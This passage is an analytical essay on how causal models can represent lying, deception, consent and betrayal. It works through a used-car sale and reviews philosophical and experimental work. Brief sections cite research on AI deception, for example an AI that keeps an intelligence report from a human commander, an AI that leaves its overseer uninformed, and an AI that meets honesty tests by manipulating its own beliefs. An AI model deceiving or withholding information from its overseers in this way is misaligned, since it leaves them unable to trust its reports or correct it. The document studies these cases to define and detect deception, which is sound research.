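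If K becomes a variable inside the model, we can run the counterfactual test for each combination of K and G. The seller then has to believe that the sale is guaranteed, because a guarantee he doesn't know about would not change what he says. The buyer can also work out what the sellers intended in the eight sales that look like hers. In five, the seller wanted only the sale, so he intended his customer to buy. In the other three, he intended only to inform her. One of the five had never had his car inspected, so he didn't lie. To identify a lie, the buyer needs to know what the seller believed as well as what he intended.

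K covers only the fault. The seller's full epistemic state also includes how he thinks the buyer will react, so a variable representing that whole state would have to take probability distributions over causal models as its values.

We could now add a variable I to the graph and set it to whatever the test returns for each K and G. But this variable would only summarise the other two, so changing it while leaving the seller's beliefs and goal alone would not change what he says. On the view that intentions are causes, however, changing I should change what he says.

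### A plan that comes to nothing

Suppose a seller who knows his car is faulty decides on Monday to warn a buyer who is coming to see it on Friday. Expecting less money for the car, he writes to his bank that he can't repay his loan this month. On Wednesday thieves steal the car. He intended to warn the buyer, but he never chose between saying "sound" and saying "faulty", so there is no action to test. Ward and colleagues restrict their definition to the intention with which somebody acts, and distinguish it from intentions for the future.

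Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cover some future intentions by looking at a whole policy. In one example, a trolley is heading for one person. The first switch sends it towards five people on a side track, and a second switch can then send it onto an empty siding. Throwing the first switch makes sense only for someone who means to throw the second, and their model attributes that intention to the agent. But in this case the agent has already begun to act on his plan.

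The Monday seller also has a policy of warning the buyer if Friday comes. His neighbour is selling a similar car and has the same beliefs about its fault and the same goal, but hasn't thought about Friday yet. He would also warn a buyer, so he has the same policy, but only the first seller has written to the bank. If a friend got the neighbour to make up his mind on Monday, without changing what he knows about the car or what he wants, the neighbour would write to his bank too. The intervention therefore changes something that K and G don't determine.

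Someone who prefers the counterfactual view could reply that the two men differ in a belief, because only the first expects to lose the sale. But he expects this because he has decided, and a belief about his own future choice would still be a further variable. A modeller can usually represent what a seller meant by something he said using the beliefs and goals already in the graph, but has to add a variable to represent what he has decided to do on Friday.

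## What must a model contain to represent deception?

Eight in every 100 sellers in the car sale call a faulty car "sound", but only four of those eight know about the fault. All eight say the same false thing, so deception must involve more than a false statement.

A lie doesn't have to be false. In *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), James Mahon recounts a story by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta thinks the man is with his cousins, but by chance the man is in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. On the traditional definition, Ibbieta lied, although he gave the guards a true belief.

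### Adding one variable at a time

A false belief in the listener isn't enough for deception either. Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers would say Steffi misled Paul but did not deceive him.

A speaker can know the truth, say something false and cause a false belief without deceiving anyone. Suppose a seller whose engine is visibly smoking jokes that it's "perfectly sound", and the buyer takes him literally. He didn't mean her to believe it, so the model must also represent his intention. He intends her to believe the engine is sound if he would have had no reason to say so had she been certain to believe it, or to buy, whatever he said.

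The false belief must also come from evidence the deceiver provides. Mahon's survey describes Andrew, who makes Ben believe in English vampires by operating on his brain. This isn't deception, but it would be if Andrew convinced Ben by writing a book of false evidence for him to read. Similarly, if a friend had already convinced the buyer that the car was sound and she ignored the seller, the seller lied to her without deceiving her.

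| Condition for deceiving the buyer about the car | Variables | Path |
|---|---|---|
| The car isn't sound | F | None |
| The seller doesn't believe that it is | K | None, though the arrow from F to K explains how he could know |
| He means her to believe it, or to act on it | K, G and the responses he expects from her | From S through B to something he wants |
| She believes it | B | None |
| She believes it because of him | S and B | From S to B, through evidence he gives her |

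The path from S to B also carries honest information. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, trained a software agent in two small games after removing the arrow from its decision to the other player's. In one game the agent became honest. In the other, it could do well only by telling the other player a number, so without the arrow it learned nothing. If we cut the arrow from S to B, no seller can lie to the buyer successfully. But she is left with the base rate of 0.8 and buys nothing, so she loses the $400 per car offered that she gains on average by listening.

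### Where the definitions disagree

On the traditional definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person so that this person will believe it. The philosophers Thomas Carson and Jennifer Saul don't require an intention to deceive. For Carson, a person lies when he makes a false statement that he doesn't believe, in a setting where he guarantees the truth of what he states. For Saul, he lies when he says something he believes to be false and believes he is in such a setting. The table compares these definitions with deception, which here includes causing somebody to keep a false belief.

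| Case | Traditional lie | Carson's lie | Saul's lie | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller says truthfully that the car passed an inspection in May, to hide a fault he found in June, and she believes it is sound | No | No | No | Yes |
| A student tells a dean who knows he cheated that he didn't, not caring whether the dean believes him | No | Yes, though disputed | Yes, though disputed | No |
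| The seller says "sound" about a faulty car and she doesn't believe him | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The seller paints over rust so that she goes on thinking the car is sound | No | No | No | Yes |

Misleading truths work because the listener draws a conclusion from them. In Mahon's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him last night. To represent this, a model of John's beliefs must relate Valentino's illness to the chance that Mary saw him.

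In Carson's example of a bald-faced lie, a dean punishes only students who confess, so a guilty student gains by denying what he did, whatever the dean believes. The causal path that motivates him, from denial to avoiding punishment, therefore doesn't pass through the dean's belief. To represent lying as Carson defines it, a model needs a variable for whether the setting makes a statement a guarantee, while Saul's definition requires one for whether the speaker thinks it does.

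Mahon doubts that either definition covers the student. Carson himself says that two cynical negotiators who expect each other to misstate their limits don't lie, because neither guarantees that his statements are true. The student seems to be in the same position if he knows that the dean knows the truth.

Someone who lies and is not believed has still lied but has not deceived anyone, because "deceive" is a success verb. Psychologists often use "deception" more loosely. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) quotes a psychological definition that includes attempts "whether successful or not" and efforts to maintain a false belief as well as to create one.

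To represent keeping someone in a false belief, the model must include time. The buyer's belief is the same before and after the seller paints over the rust, so we have to compare it with the belief she would have formed if she had seen the rust. S also needs a value for silence, because in the car sale it can only be "sound" or "faulty". Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count merely allowing someone to go on being wrong as deception, and also keeping someone from learning a truth. Mahon objects to including the latter because a person who has never considered a question is ignorant, not mistaken.

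Definitions also differ on how unsure the deceiver may be. One of Carson's definitions of deception requires only that the deceiver doesn't believe the proposition, not that he believes it false. Suppose that believing something means giving it a probability of at least 0.9. The four sellers without an inspection give the car a probability of 0.8 of being sound, so they don't believe that it is. Their buyers give it 80/88, or about 0.91, so they do. All eight buyers in our market then count as deceived, although three of the sellers were trying to inform their buyers.

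In self-deception, the seller and the buyer would be the same person, so K and B would be one variable, which can't hold two opposite beliefs at once. The definitions above avoid this problem by requiring another person, but a model can also avoid it by using separate variables for a person's beliefs at different times. For example, a man who hears a knocking noise in his car on Monday might read only reassuring stories about knocking noises all week, and by Friday sincerely say his car is in good condition. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) note in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* that an AI system could similarly meet some definitions of honesty by manipulating its own beliefs.

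### Belief as a way of acting

Sahbane and colleagues define belief by behaviour alone. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it is false. One agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver does not believe it.

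In the car sale, the buyer pays $5,000 after hearing that the car is sound. She would also have paid if she had seen that it was sound, and would have refused if she had seen the fault, so she believes it is sound. We don't need to know what probability she assigns to this or choose a threshold for belief. A modeller can apply the same test to a company or a computer program without deciding whether it has a mind. Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into an algorithm that checks every possible setting of a small game.

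But the test can give the wrong result for a cautious person. At a price of $5,500, the buyer would gain $500 from a sound car and lose $5,500 on a faulty one, so she will buy only if she is about 92% sure that the car is sound. Suppose that she is only 91% sure after hearing the seller. She refuses, as she would if she had seen the fault, and she would have bought if she had seen that the car was sound. By the behavioural test, she believes that the car is faulty, although she thinks it is very probably sound.

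The test also has trouble with the deceiver. In a war game that Sahbane and colleagues analyse, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and knows whether it is. It can defend or retreat, and its opponent sees the choice and decides whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only a weak army. The army gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In equilibrium it always defends, and the opponent attacks only an army that retreats.

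When the army is weak, the opponent behaves as if it had seen a strong one, so the opponent has a false belief. The army doesn't count as believing that it is strong, because it would defend either way. The test therefore detects the deception. For the same reason, however, the army doesn't count as believing that it is weak, even though it has observed its weakness.

The seller who wants only the sale is like the army. He says "sound" whatever he knows, so judged on that choice alone, he has no belief about the fault. Under the behavioural definition, five of our eight sellers are deceivers: the four who know about the fault, and one who wants only the sale but never had an inspection. Adding K to the model separates that last seller from the other four, because he thinks the car is probably sound and they know it isn't. His behaviour could also reveal the difference if the model included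 another decision, such as whether to lend the car to his daughter.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also favours a functional view of belief for language models over a representational view, on which a belief requires an internal structure that reflects the proposition. The functional view is still hard to apply in practice, because an experimenter who changes a model's situation to see how it responds may have changed its belief or only prompted it to play a role.

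### Lying to someone who expects lies

The seller's lie works only because most sellers are honest. Let g be the share of sellers who the buyer thinks want only the sale. After hearing "sound", her probability that the car is sound is

80 / (84 + 16g).

When g is above 0.75, this falls below the 5/6 she needs. So a liar who wants her to buy has to consider what she thinks of sellers like him. If he expects her to think that 90% of them are after her money, calling the car "sound" is pointless. He might do better to point out a worn tyre first, because she may take that as a sign of honesty. This will fail too if she suspects his motive.

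Mahon's survey includes a joke in which Pavel tells Trofim, who distrusts him, that he is going to Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar for saying "Pinsk" so that Trofim will think he is going to Minsk, when he is really going to Pinsk. If Pavel expected the distrust, he was using a true statement to deceive. A more devious Pavel might be going to Minsk and say "Pinsk" because he expects Trofim to see through the trick he used last time and so believe him. Pavel says the same words in both cases, so a model has to include what he expects Trofim to think of him.

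Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, tested whether people consider a listener's reasoning when they lie. In their game, a sender draws ten marbles from a box and reports how many are red. The receiver sees the box but not the draw. If the receiver accepts a report of r red marbles, the sender gets r points and the receiver gets 10 − r. If the receiver rejects a lie, the receiver gains 5 points and the sender loses 5. If the receiver rejects a true report, the sender still gets r points and the receiver gets 5 fewer than for accepting it.

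Players try to win by as many points as possible, so a receiver who hears "seven" should reject it if the chance of a lie is above 26%. The threshold for "two" is 56%, because the receiver loses fewer points by accepting a low report. A report must also be plausible. Exactly seven red marbles come up in 20% of draws if 80% of the marbles in the box are red, but in fewer than one draw in a thousand if 20% are red.

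The researchers' model combines these considerations. With k for the true number of red marbles, the receiver's expected value of rejecting a report is

EV(reject | r) ∝ Σ U(reject, r, k) × P(r | k) × P(k),

where the sum runs over the possible values of k and U is the receiver's payoff. The middle factor is the probability that the sender would report r after drawing k. The sender in turn chooses r using the probability that the receiver will reject it, so each calculation depends on the other. In a contest, this can go round in circles. Oey and colleagues therefore assume that each player expects a mixture of opponents who reason to different depths, starting with one who accepts or rejects at random.

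Three simpler models served as alternatives. In one, everybody adds a small amount to the truth. In another, only some people do. In the last, senders want points but think that receivers reject at random. None predicts that the size of a lie depends on the mixture of marbles in the box.

In the first experiment, 212 students each played 100 rounds, alternating between sender and receiver. As senders, some were paid for red marbles and others for blue. The table shows the average false report when the true number was five, and the report that receivers were most likely to accept.

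| Red marbles in the box | False report, sender paid for red | False report, sender paid for blue | Most accepted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.80 | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| 50% | 5.48 | 5.00 | 5.13 |
| 80% | 6.33 | 5.52 | 5.82 |

Senders' lies and receivers' suspicions both varied with the contents of the box. Senders also lied more often when the truth was bad for them, and receivers were more suspicious of reports that favoured the sender. But senders might have been judging how plausible a lie was from their own view of the box, without thinking about the receiver.

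The second experiment, with 258 students, separated the sender's view from the receiver's. The receiver saw only part of the box through a window, while the sender saw all of it and knew what the receiver could see. The receiver's view had a much larger effect on false reports than the sender's own view (effect sizes of 0.119 and 0.003). Senders' own knowledge still biased their estimates of what the receiver believed.

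Oey and colleagues conclude that both sides reason at least two levels deep. The second experiment clearly shows that senders consider what receivers believe about the marbles. It is weaker evidence that senders consider what receivers believe about them, since a sender could follow the rule "say a number that will look ordinary to the receiver" without thinking about that. Players were also led to believe that their opponent was a person when it was a computer, and alternating roles may have made them more attentive to the other side than liars usually are.

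Liars often don't know what their target has seen. Tan, Jara-Ettinger and Berke propose in *Reasoning about knowledge in lie production* that liars consider what private information the target may have. A car seller who thinks the buyer may have spoken to the seller's mechanic has a reason not to claim falsely that the car passed inspection last week.

### Without the belief variable

Oey and colleagues couldn't tell what their players intended, so they counted every false report as a lie, including slips. That matters little in a game where most false reports probably were lies. In the car sale, suppose we remove K and B and say that a seller deceives a buyer when he makes a false statement that costs her money.

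| What happened | By statements and outcomes | With beliefs in the model |
|---|---|---|
| A seller without an inspection sincerely says "sound", and the buyer loses $5,000 | Deception | Honest mistake |
| A seller wrongly convinced that his car is faulty says "sound", and she gains $1,000 | No deception | A lie that leaves her with a true belief |
| A seller mentions the inspection in May to hide the fault he found in June, and she loses $5,000 | No deception | Deception by a true statement |
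| A seller lies about a fault, and she doesn't believe him and leaves | No deception | A lie that fails |

*How Entangled is Factuality and Deception in German?* (2024) uses texts by people who argued for assigned statements, some true and some false, and later reported whether they believed them. If someone doubts that camels store fat in their humps but argues that they do, the text counts as deceptive even though the claim is true. But belief alone can't settle whether a writer is being deceptive, because these writers were assigned to be persuasive, and a debater who argues for a side she rejects needn't mean to deceive anyone.

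Other researchers drop only some of the mental states. *AI Deception* (a 2025 survey) sets aside the signaller's intentions but keeps the receiver's false belief and requires that the signaller benefit from the resulting action. By that standard, all eight sellers of faulty cars deceive their buyers, because they all get paid. Ward and colleagues leave out explicit beliefs and intentions. They ask whether one agent has an incentive to influence another's decision by signalling some fact, and whether the other would act differently if it saw that fact directly.

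This comparison can identify a misleading truth, which the rule about statements and outcomes misses. It also covers an AI that keeps an intelligence report from a human commander to prevent a nuclear launch, even if the AI has never read the report. In another example from Ward and colleagues, an AI is rewarded for making precise predictions that its human overseer can't understand, and it leaves the overseer uninformed only as a side effect. They describe this generality as both a strength and a weakness.

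The argument for such definitions is that the victim's loss doesn't depend on what the other party was thinking. Ward and colleagues prove that if a signaller affects the target's payoff only through the target's decision, the target does best when the signaller is truthful. Someone who only wants to reduce the number of faulty cars sold as sound could reasonably ignore what sellers believe.

A rule that punished only sellers who knew about the fault would also be easy to evade. Suppose the 25 sellers in 100 who want only the sale all stop having their cars inspected. Nobody then lies about a known fault, but five of the 25 have faulty cars and call them sound. Three honest sellers who never had an inspection do the same, so buyers still get eight faulty cars. Fining every false "sound" would remove the advantage of not knowing, but it would also punish the three honest sellers. The behavioural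 test would pick out only the other five, because each of them would have said "sound" even if he had seen the fault. Applying the test requires knowing what each seller would have said, and a record of statements and losses doesn't contain that.

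## Do consent and betrayal need more than beliefs and intentions?

Four buyers in every 100 pay for a faulty car because the seller lied about it. Each agreed to the price, but whether they consented to the sale is a further question, because consent changes what other people are allowed to do. Taking $5,000 from a stranger's bag is theft unless she consents. In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, Hurd (1996) compares the power of consent to magic, since a nod can make a forbidden act permissible.

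Betrayal also seems to depend on more than what people believed and intended. If the seller lies to the buyer, he cheats her, and if he is her oldest friend he also betrays her, although the fault, his belief and his words may be the same as if he were a stranger.

### A state of mind or an act?

Suppose the seller is out and has left the key in his car. A buyer arrives early and wants to drive it round the block. He would be happy to let her, but he has done nothing to show it.

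According to the Mental View, a person can consent through a mental state alone, without expressing it. *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* (Dougherty 2019) describes several versions of this view. For Hurd, consenting to something means intending that it happen. For the legal theorist Peter Westen it means acquiescing in it, and for the legal philosopher Larry Alexander it means intending to give up any complaint about it. Dougherty defends a Behavioral View, on which consent always requires some public behaviour, and requires communication when the stakes are high.

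Let W be 1 if the seller is willing and C be 1 if he has shown it. The table gives the verdict on the test drive.

| Willing (W) | Has shown it (C) | Willingness is enough | Behaviour is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| 1 | 0 | Permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| 0 | 1 | Not permitted | Permitted | Not permitted |
| 0 | 0 | Not permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted |

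The permission equals W in the first theory, C in the second and min(W, C) in the third. On the Mental View, C matters only because the buyer learns about W from it.

Her beliefs affect how much we blame her, not whether she had permission. Suppose the seller is willing but she thinks he isn't, and she drives off anyway. On the Mental View, she hasn't wronged him, but she has acted culpably, like a man who takes his own umbrella while trying to steal someone else's.

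Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, accept that a promise doesn't exist until the other person has heard it, but they deny that the same is true of consent. They also argue that the Behavioral View leads us to blame the wrong people. The best example for their objection comes from Dougherty, who describes two shy people who have sex that both want. Each correctly assumes that the other wants it, but neither says so. On Dougherty's view, this is sex without consent. Forcing sex on someone known to be unwilling is also sex without consent, so Alexander and colleagues object that the law would have to treat the two cases alike.

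Dougherty replies that an act either is or isn't permissible, but impermissible acts can be wrong to very different degrees. The law could define two offences and punish sex against someone's will much more severely than sex without communicated consent, or it could leave the latter out of the criminal law. His reply is consistent, but his view then needs W as well as C, because C has the same value in both cases. He also notes that philosophers report opposite intuitions about such cases, so another example is unlikely to settle the dispute.

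*Permissive consent* holds that many kinds of behaviour besides speech can give consent, so C would need to cover gestures and habits too. *The Case for Consent Pluralism* argues that more than one of the rival candidates for consent can turn a prohibition into a permission, and that none of them necessarily does. If that is right, willingness may be enough for a test drive while surgery requires a signature, and the equation for the permission varies with the act.

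### Informed, competent and free

Most accounts add that a yes counts as consent only if the person gives it knowingly, competently and freely. Each condition restricts a different part of the causal model.

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that a person must understand what she is authorising. A strict version would require that she have no false belief that changes her decision. All eight buyers of faulty cars fail it, because none would have bought the car if her belief B had matched the facts. The strict version would therefore undo the four sales based on honest mistakes along with the four based on lies. American contract law has a narrower rule, under which a buyer can cancel if the seller knowingly made a false statement to get her agreement and she reasonably relied on it. This rule depends on how her belief came about, along the path from K through S and B to D,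 so it covers only the four lies.

Competence concerns the equation for her decision. Someone who is very drunk may have accurate beliefs and still give an answer that does not depend on what she wants.

A threat takes away freedom by changing the consequences of refusing. Suppose a seller tells the buyer about the fault, but says he will publish a secret of hers unless she buys. If keeping the secret is worth $7,000 to her, she will pay $5,000 for a worthless car, even though her belief about the car is accurate and she reasons well. But an ordinary offer has the same causal structure. A seller who wants $5,000 for a sound car also attaches a consequence to refusing, because the buyer won't get the car. We call the first proposal a threat because the first seller has no right to publish the secret, while the second has a right to keep his car. That difference isn't in the beliefs, desires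 or payoffs, so the condition of freedom already relies on a judgement about who is entitled to what.

Outsiders may also misjudge how free someone felt. *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (Sommers and Bohns, 2019) reports two laboratory studies in which experimenters approached 209 people with a highly intrusive request. Sommers and Bohns warn that people who judge police searches afterwards are likely to underestimate how much pressure suspects felt to agree.

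### People who say that a deceived person consented

In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) tested whether ordinary people share the textbook view. American adults read short stories in which someone says yes only because of a deliberate lie, and the liar knows that the person would have refused if told the truth. Between 48 and 100 people rated each of the stories below on a scale from 0 (no consent at all) to 100.

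| What the person agreed to | The lie | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a house | The seller denies that it has termites | 73 |
| Ankle surgery | The surgeon says that insurance will pay | 67 |
| A police search | The police say they want drugs, but they want guns | 82 |
| Taking part in research | The investigator misstates the purpose | 73 |
| Sex | A married man says he is single | 77 |

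A nationally representative sample gave similar answers. Participants weren't excusing the liars, since they rated the married man 13 out of 100 for likeability and 85 for wrongness.

To test whether participants simply took "consent" to mean saying yes, Sommers compared the married man's lie with a man's threat to reveal a woman's embarrassing secret unless she slept with him. People in a pilot study had rated the lie and the threat about equally wrong. The woman said yes in both stories, but the average consent rating was 76 after the lie and 31 after the threat. Participants often explained that the deceived woman had made her own choice, while the blackmailed woman had none.

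Another experiment tested whether getting someone's agreement by lying changes how much punishment people think the liar deserves. Sophia is about to have surgery on her ankle, and her surgeon offers to fix a bunion at the same time. She wants this only if her insurance covers it. In one version he tells her truthfully that it doesn't, she refuses, and he operates anyway. In the other he falsely says that it does, she agrees, and he operates. The average consent rating was 8 when she refused and 42 when he lied. Participants also thought he deserved less punishment for the operation itself when he had lied (5.0 against 6.2 on a seven-point scale).

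The surgeon's lie therefore made a difference, but 42 is still below the middle of the scale. Participants also voted as jurors on whether he had committed battery, which the experiment defined as touching someone without authorisation. After the lie, 60% voted that he had, compared with 69% after the refusal, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Many people seem to think a deceived patient consents to some extent, but fewer think her consent authorises the operation.

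### Which lies undo consent?

People think some lies do undo consent. When a man got into a woman's bed by pretending to be her boyfriend, his twin brother, the average consent rating was only 26. The rating could be low because the lie is about who the man is or because his identity matters a great deal to the woman, so Sommers ran an experiment to separate the two explanations.

In one of its three stories, a man buys something from a shop to earn reward points for a trip to Europe. He hardly cares what he buys, because he will give it to charity. The shop assistant lies about either the item or the points. The man would not have bought anything if he had known the truth about the points, but the truth about the item would have made little difference to him. A test based on what would have changed his decision therefore implies that the lie about the points undoes his consent. The 604 participants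 tended to judge the opposite in all three stories. They agreed that the points mattered more to him, but they saw less consent when the assistant lied about the item.

Sommers concludes that, for most people, a lie undoes consent if it turns the activity into a different one. Lawyers similarly distinguish fraud about the act itself from fraud about the reasons for doing it. Critics complain that no principle determines where the line falls. In *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, Sommers (2023) tried to identify the "essential" features of an activity without relying on people's views about consent, using two linguistic tests of how people describe actions. The "by" test predicted judgements of consent, but the "basically doing" test did not.

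*Not What I Agreed To* explains such cases differently. The deceived person gives valid consent, but to something other than what happened, and semantic conventions determine what the agreement covered. In a model, the consent variable's value would then be a set of acts, and permission would depend on whether the actual act belongs to that set. If a seller takes the buyer's money and delivers a different car, the delivery is outside the set. It is less clear whether "this car" means "this car, in sound condition". That depends on how people around them use the words, not on the buyer's belief or the seller's intention.

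### Having the capacity and using it

Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, examined the condition of competence. A person may be able to weigh a choice sensibly but not do so. In their first study, people read about somebody who agrees to surgery, sex or a police search. He either thinks it through, could think it through but doesn't, or is incapable of it. The second study used only stories about surgery. When the patient didn't think it through, he acted on impulse, peer pressure or superstition, or without information he could have obtained, and agreed to surgery although it was the wrong choice for him.

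In the third study, Sam asks Jessica, who is in hospital, whether he may sell her diamond bracelet. She says yes, and he sells it to Melanie, who knows nothing about this. Participants rated consent from 1 to 7, and in the last study they also said who now owned the bracelet.

| The person who says yes | Consent, study 1 | Consent, study 2 | Consent, study 3 | Say Melanie owns the bracelet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
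| Can think it through, and does | 5.98 | 6.15 | 5.84 | 81% |
| Can think it through, but doesn't | 6.38 | 5.93 | 4.80 | 57% |
| Can't think it through | 4.78 | 5.21 | 2.75 | 21% |

Having the capacity mattered in every study, but using it made little difference in the first two, although participants in the first study thought the careless person had probably made a worse choice. Using it mattered somewhat in the third study, but participants also doubted that a woman recovering in hospital was as capable as the story described her.

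To represent this, let R be 1 if the person thinks the choice through and 0 if not. Most participants care whether R could have been 1, rather than whether it was, and whether the person's answer would then have followed their values. This is a fact about the equation for the decision, and it holds even when R is 0.

The bracelet case also shows that consent affects people outside the agreement. Participants thought Sam was wrong to sell the bracelet when Jessica had agreed carelessly, yet most still thought Melanie could keep it. A single score for how badly Sam behaved could not explain both judgments.

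In the first two studies, even the person who was incapable of deciding scored above the midpoint of 4, so participants thought his consent was weaker but still present. The third study dropped 150 of its 303 participants, mostly for failing attention checks.

Demaree-Cotton and Sommers suggest that their result may help to explain the earlier one, because someone who has heard a lie can still reason normally. On this account, people keep the textbook conditions of competence and freedom but require information only about the basic nature of the act. This doesn't show that the textbook is wrong. Its conditions are meant to let each person decide by their own standards, and a lie about the reward points stops the man in the shop from doing so. But a modeller who wants to predict what a buyer will say about her own case can't assume that she applies the textbook conditions.

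### Reliance that can be betrayed

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trusting someone from merely relying on him. For Baier, trusting someone means accepting that he could harm you while not expecting him to bear you ill will. Immanuel Kant's neighbours are said to have relied on his regular walks to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

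Betrayal therefore needs more than a disappointed expectation. The victim must rely on the betrayer, meaning that she would have chosen differently if she had expected him to act differently, and he must know that she relies on him. They must also have a relationship that makes it fitting for her to rely on him, because the first two conditions are not enough on their own. Kant may not have known about the clock, but telling him would not have obliged him to get up. A burglar may rely on a householder to leave for work at eight, but if the householder finds out and stays home, he doesn't betray the burglar.

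The buyer's reliance and the seller's knowledge of it are easy to add to the car sale. The buyer relies on the seller's word because the path from S through B to D changes what she does. He knows she relies on it if he expects her to buy after hearing "sound". These conditions hold whether he is a stranger or her oldest friend, so the model needs a variable for their history to distinguish the two sales. That they have been friends for 30 years is an ordinary fact, but it does not by itself establish that she was entitled to rely on him.

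Betrayal doesn't require deception either. A friend who openly repeats a secret to her employer betrays her without giving anybody a false belief.

### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

In ordinary game theory, each player's payoff depends on what everybody does. In *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (1989), the economists John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti let it also depend on the players' beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. Their games can therefore include a motive that matters for betrayal, the wish not to let someone down.

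Suppose Rosa and Karl can each have 10 points for certain. Rosa can instead trust Karl with the decision. If he shares, both get 15. If he takes advantage of her, she gets 8 and he gets 22. Let q be the probability she gives to his sharing. After trusting him she expects

15q + 8(1 − q) = 8 + 7q

points, so if he takes advantage of her she falls 7q points short of what she expected. Karl doesn't see q. Let q′ be his estimate of it, which is a second-order belief. In the simplest version of guilt in Battigalli and Dufwenberg's *Guilt in Games* (2007), every point of disappointment that he causes costs him θ points. Taking advantage of her is then worth 22 − 7θq′ to him, and sharing is worth 15. He shares if

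θq′ > 1.

If θ is 1.5 and he thinks she is certain he will share, taking advantage is worth 11.5, so he shares. If he thinks she puts the chance at 50%, taking advantage is worth 16.75, so he doesn't share. The points and his character are the same in both cases, so his choice changes only because of his belief about her belief.

Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti define an equilibrium in which all players choose their best action and have correct beliefs. In one equilibrium of the example, Rosa expects him to share, trusts him and is right. In another, she expects him not to share, keeps her 10 points, and is also right about what he would have done.

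Their theory uses only the beliefs that players hold before the game starts. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's *Dynamic Psychological Games* (2009) lets payoffs depend on beliefs that change during play, as Karl's can. If Rosa cares only about her points, she gains by trusting him only if 8 + 7q is above 10, which means q is above 2/7. Once she has trusted him, he can infer that she expects at least that much. If θ is above 3.5, that inference is enough to make him share, whatever he believed beforehand.

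### Is betrayal worse than bad luck?

People in Rosa's position may mind losing to a person more than losing to chance. In *Trust, Risk and Betrayal* (2004), Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser used the payoffs in the example and asked first players for the lowest probability of the good outcome at which they would give up the certain 10 points. Someone who cares only about the average number of points should answer 2/7, or about 29%.

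The average answer was 37% when chance decided and there was no second player, 32% when chance decided but a second player received the other payoff, and 54% when the second player decided. The second and third versions have the same unequal outcome of 8 points against 22, so a dislike of inequality can't explain the increase from 32% to 54%. If the first player is otherwise neutral about risk, an answer of 32% means that the bad outcome is about 0.4 points worse for her than its payoff, and an answer of 54% means that it is about 3.9 points worse. Bohnet and Zeckhauser called the difference betrayal aversion.

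Later researchers have proposed other explanations. People may dislike odds they don't know, and they may find a stranger's choice harder to judge than a lottery. The economists Chen Li, Uyanga Turmunkh and Peter Wakker argue that this attitude to unknown odds must be separated from a dislike of betrayal. The answers may also reflect what participants expect others to do. In principle, the lowest acceptable probability shouldn't depend on how likely the good outcome is, but a participant who thinks most people share may see no reason to accept a probability below the usual rate of sharing.

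In *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt You* (2012), Jason Aimone and Daniel Houser held the chance of betrayal fixed and varied whether investors could find out that their own partner had betrayed them. The possibility of finding out reduced investment by about a third. Since the money and the odds were the same, this supports betrayal aversion. It also suggests that betrayal hurts partly because the investor learns of it. A model of the investor then needs a variable for what she will believe afterwards, as well as one for what her partner did.

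### Do people avoid letting others down?

Karl's side of the game predicts that people behave better when they think others expect more of them. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested this in *Promises and Partnership* (2006). Their second player could take all the money or choose an option that usually paid the first player well but failed one time in six. A first player who got nothing therefore couldn't tell whether the second player had taken the money or the option had failed. When second players could send a message first, the share who chose the cooperative option rose from 44% to 67%. Those who cooperated also believed that the first player expected more of them.

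That correlation could also arise because generous people assume that everybody expects generosity. In *Testing Guilt Aversion* (2010), Tore Ellingsen and colleagues asked first players what they expected and passed the answers on to second players, who then did not have to guess. Across three experiments, the correlation between the first player's expectation and the second player's generosity was close to zero.

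An average of zero could hide people who respond in opposite ways. In *The Limits of Guilt* (2017), Loukas Balafoutas and Helena Fornwagner found that people dividing a sum of money gave more as the recipient's expectations rose to half of the sum, but gave less when recipients expected more than half. Expectations had the effect that guilt aversion predicts only when they stayed within what most people would call a fair share.

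Christoph Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) separated the effect of making a promise from the effect of the expectations it creates. Pairs of players exchanged messages, and Vanberg then gave some of the deciding players a new partner without telling the recipients. A recipient whose first partner had made her a promise therefore still had high expectations, although her new partner had not made the promise and could only read it. Deciding players kept their own promises more often than promises made by others, even though they believed that recipients expected about as much in both cases.

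Guilt aversion may well be real for some people in some games, but the evidence doesn't support a motive that depends on expectations alone. Expectations seem to matter most when the other person has a claim to what she expects. The formula for Karl's guilt leaves out such claims, so it implies that he could avoid guilt by persuading Rosa to expect nothing. If a brother has let his sister down so often that she no longer expects anything from him, the formula predicts that he will feel no guilt about taking advantage of her again, but she could reasonably call it a betrayal.

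### Where the permission goes

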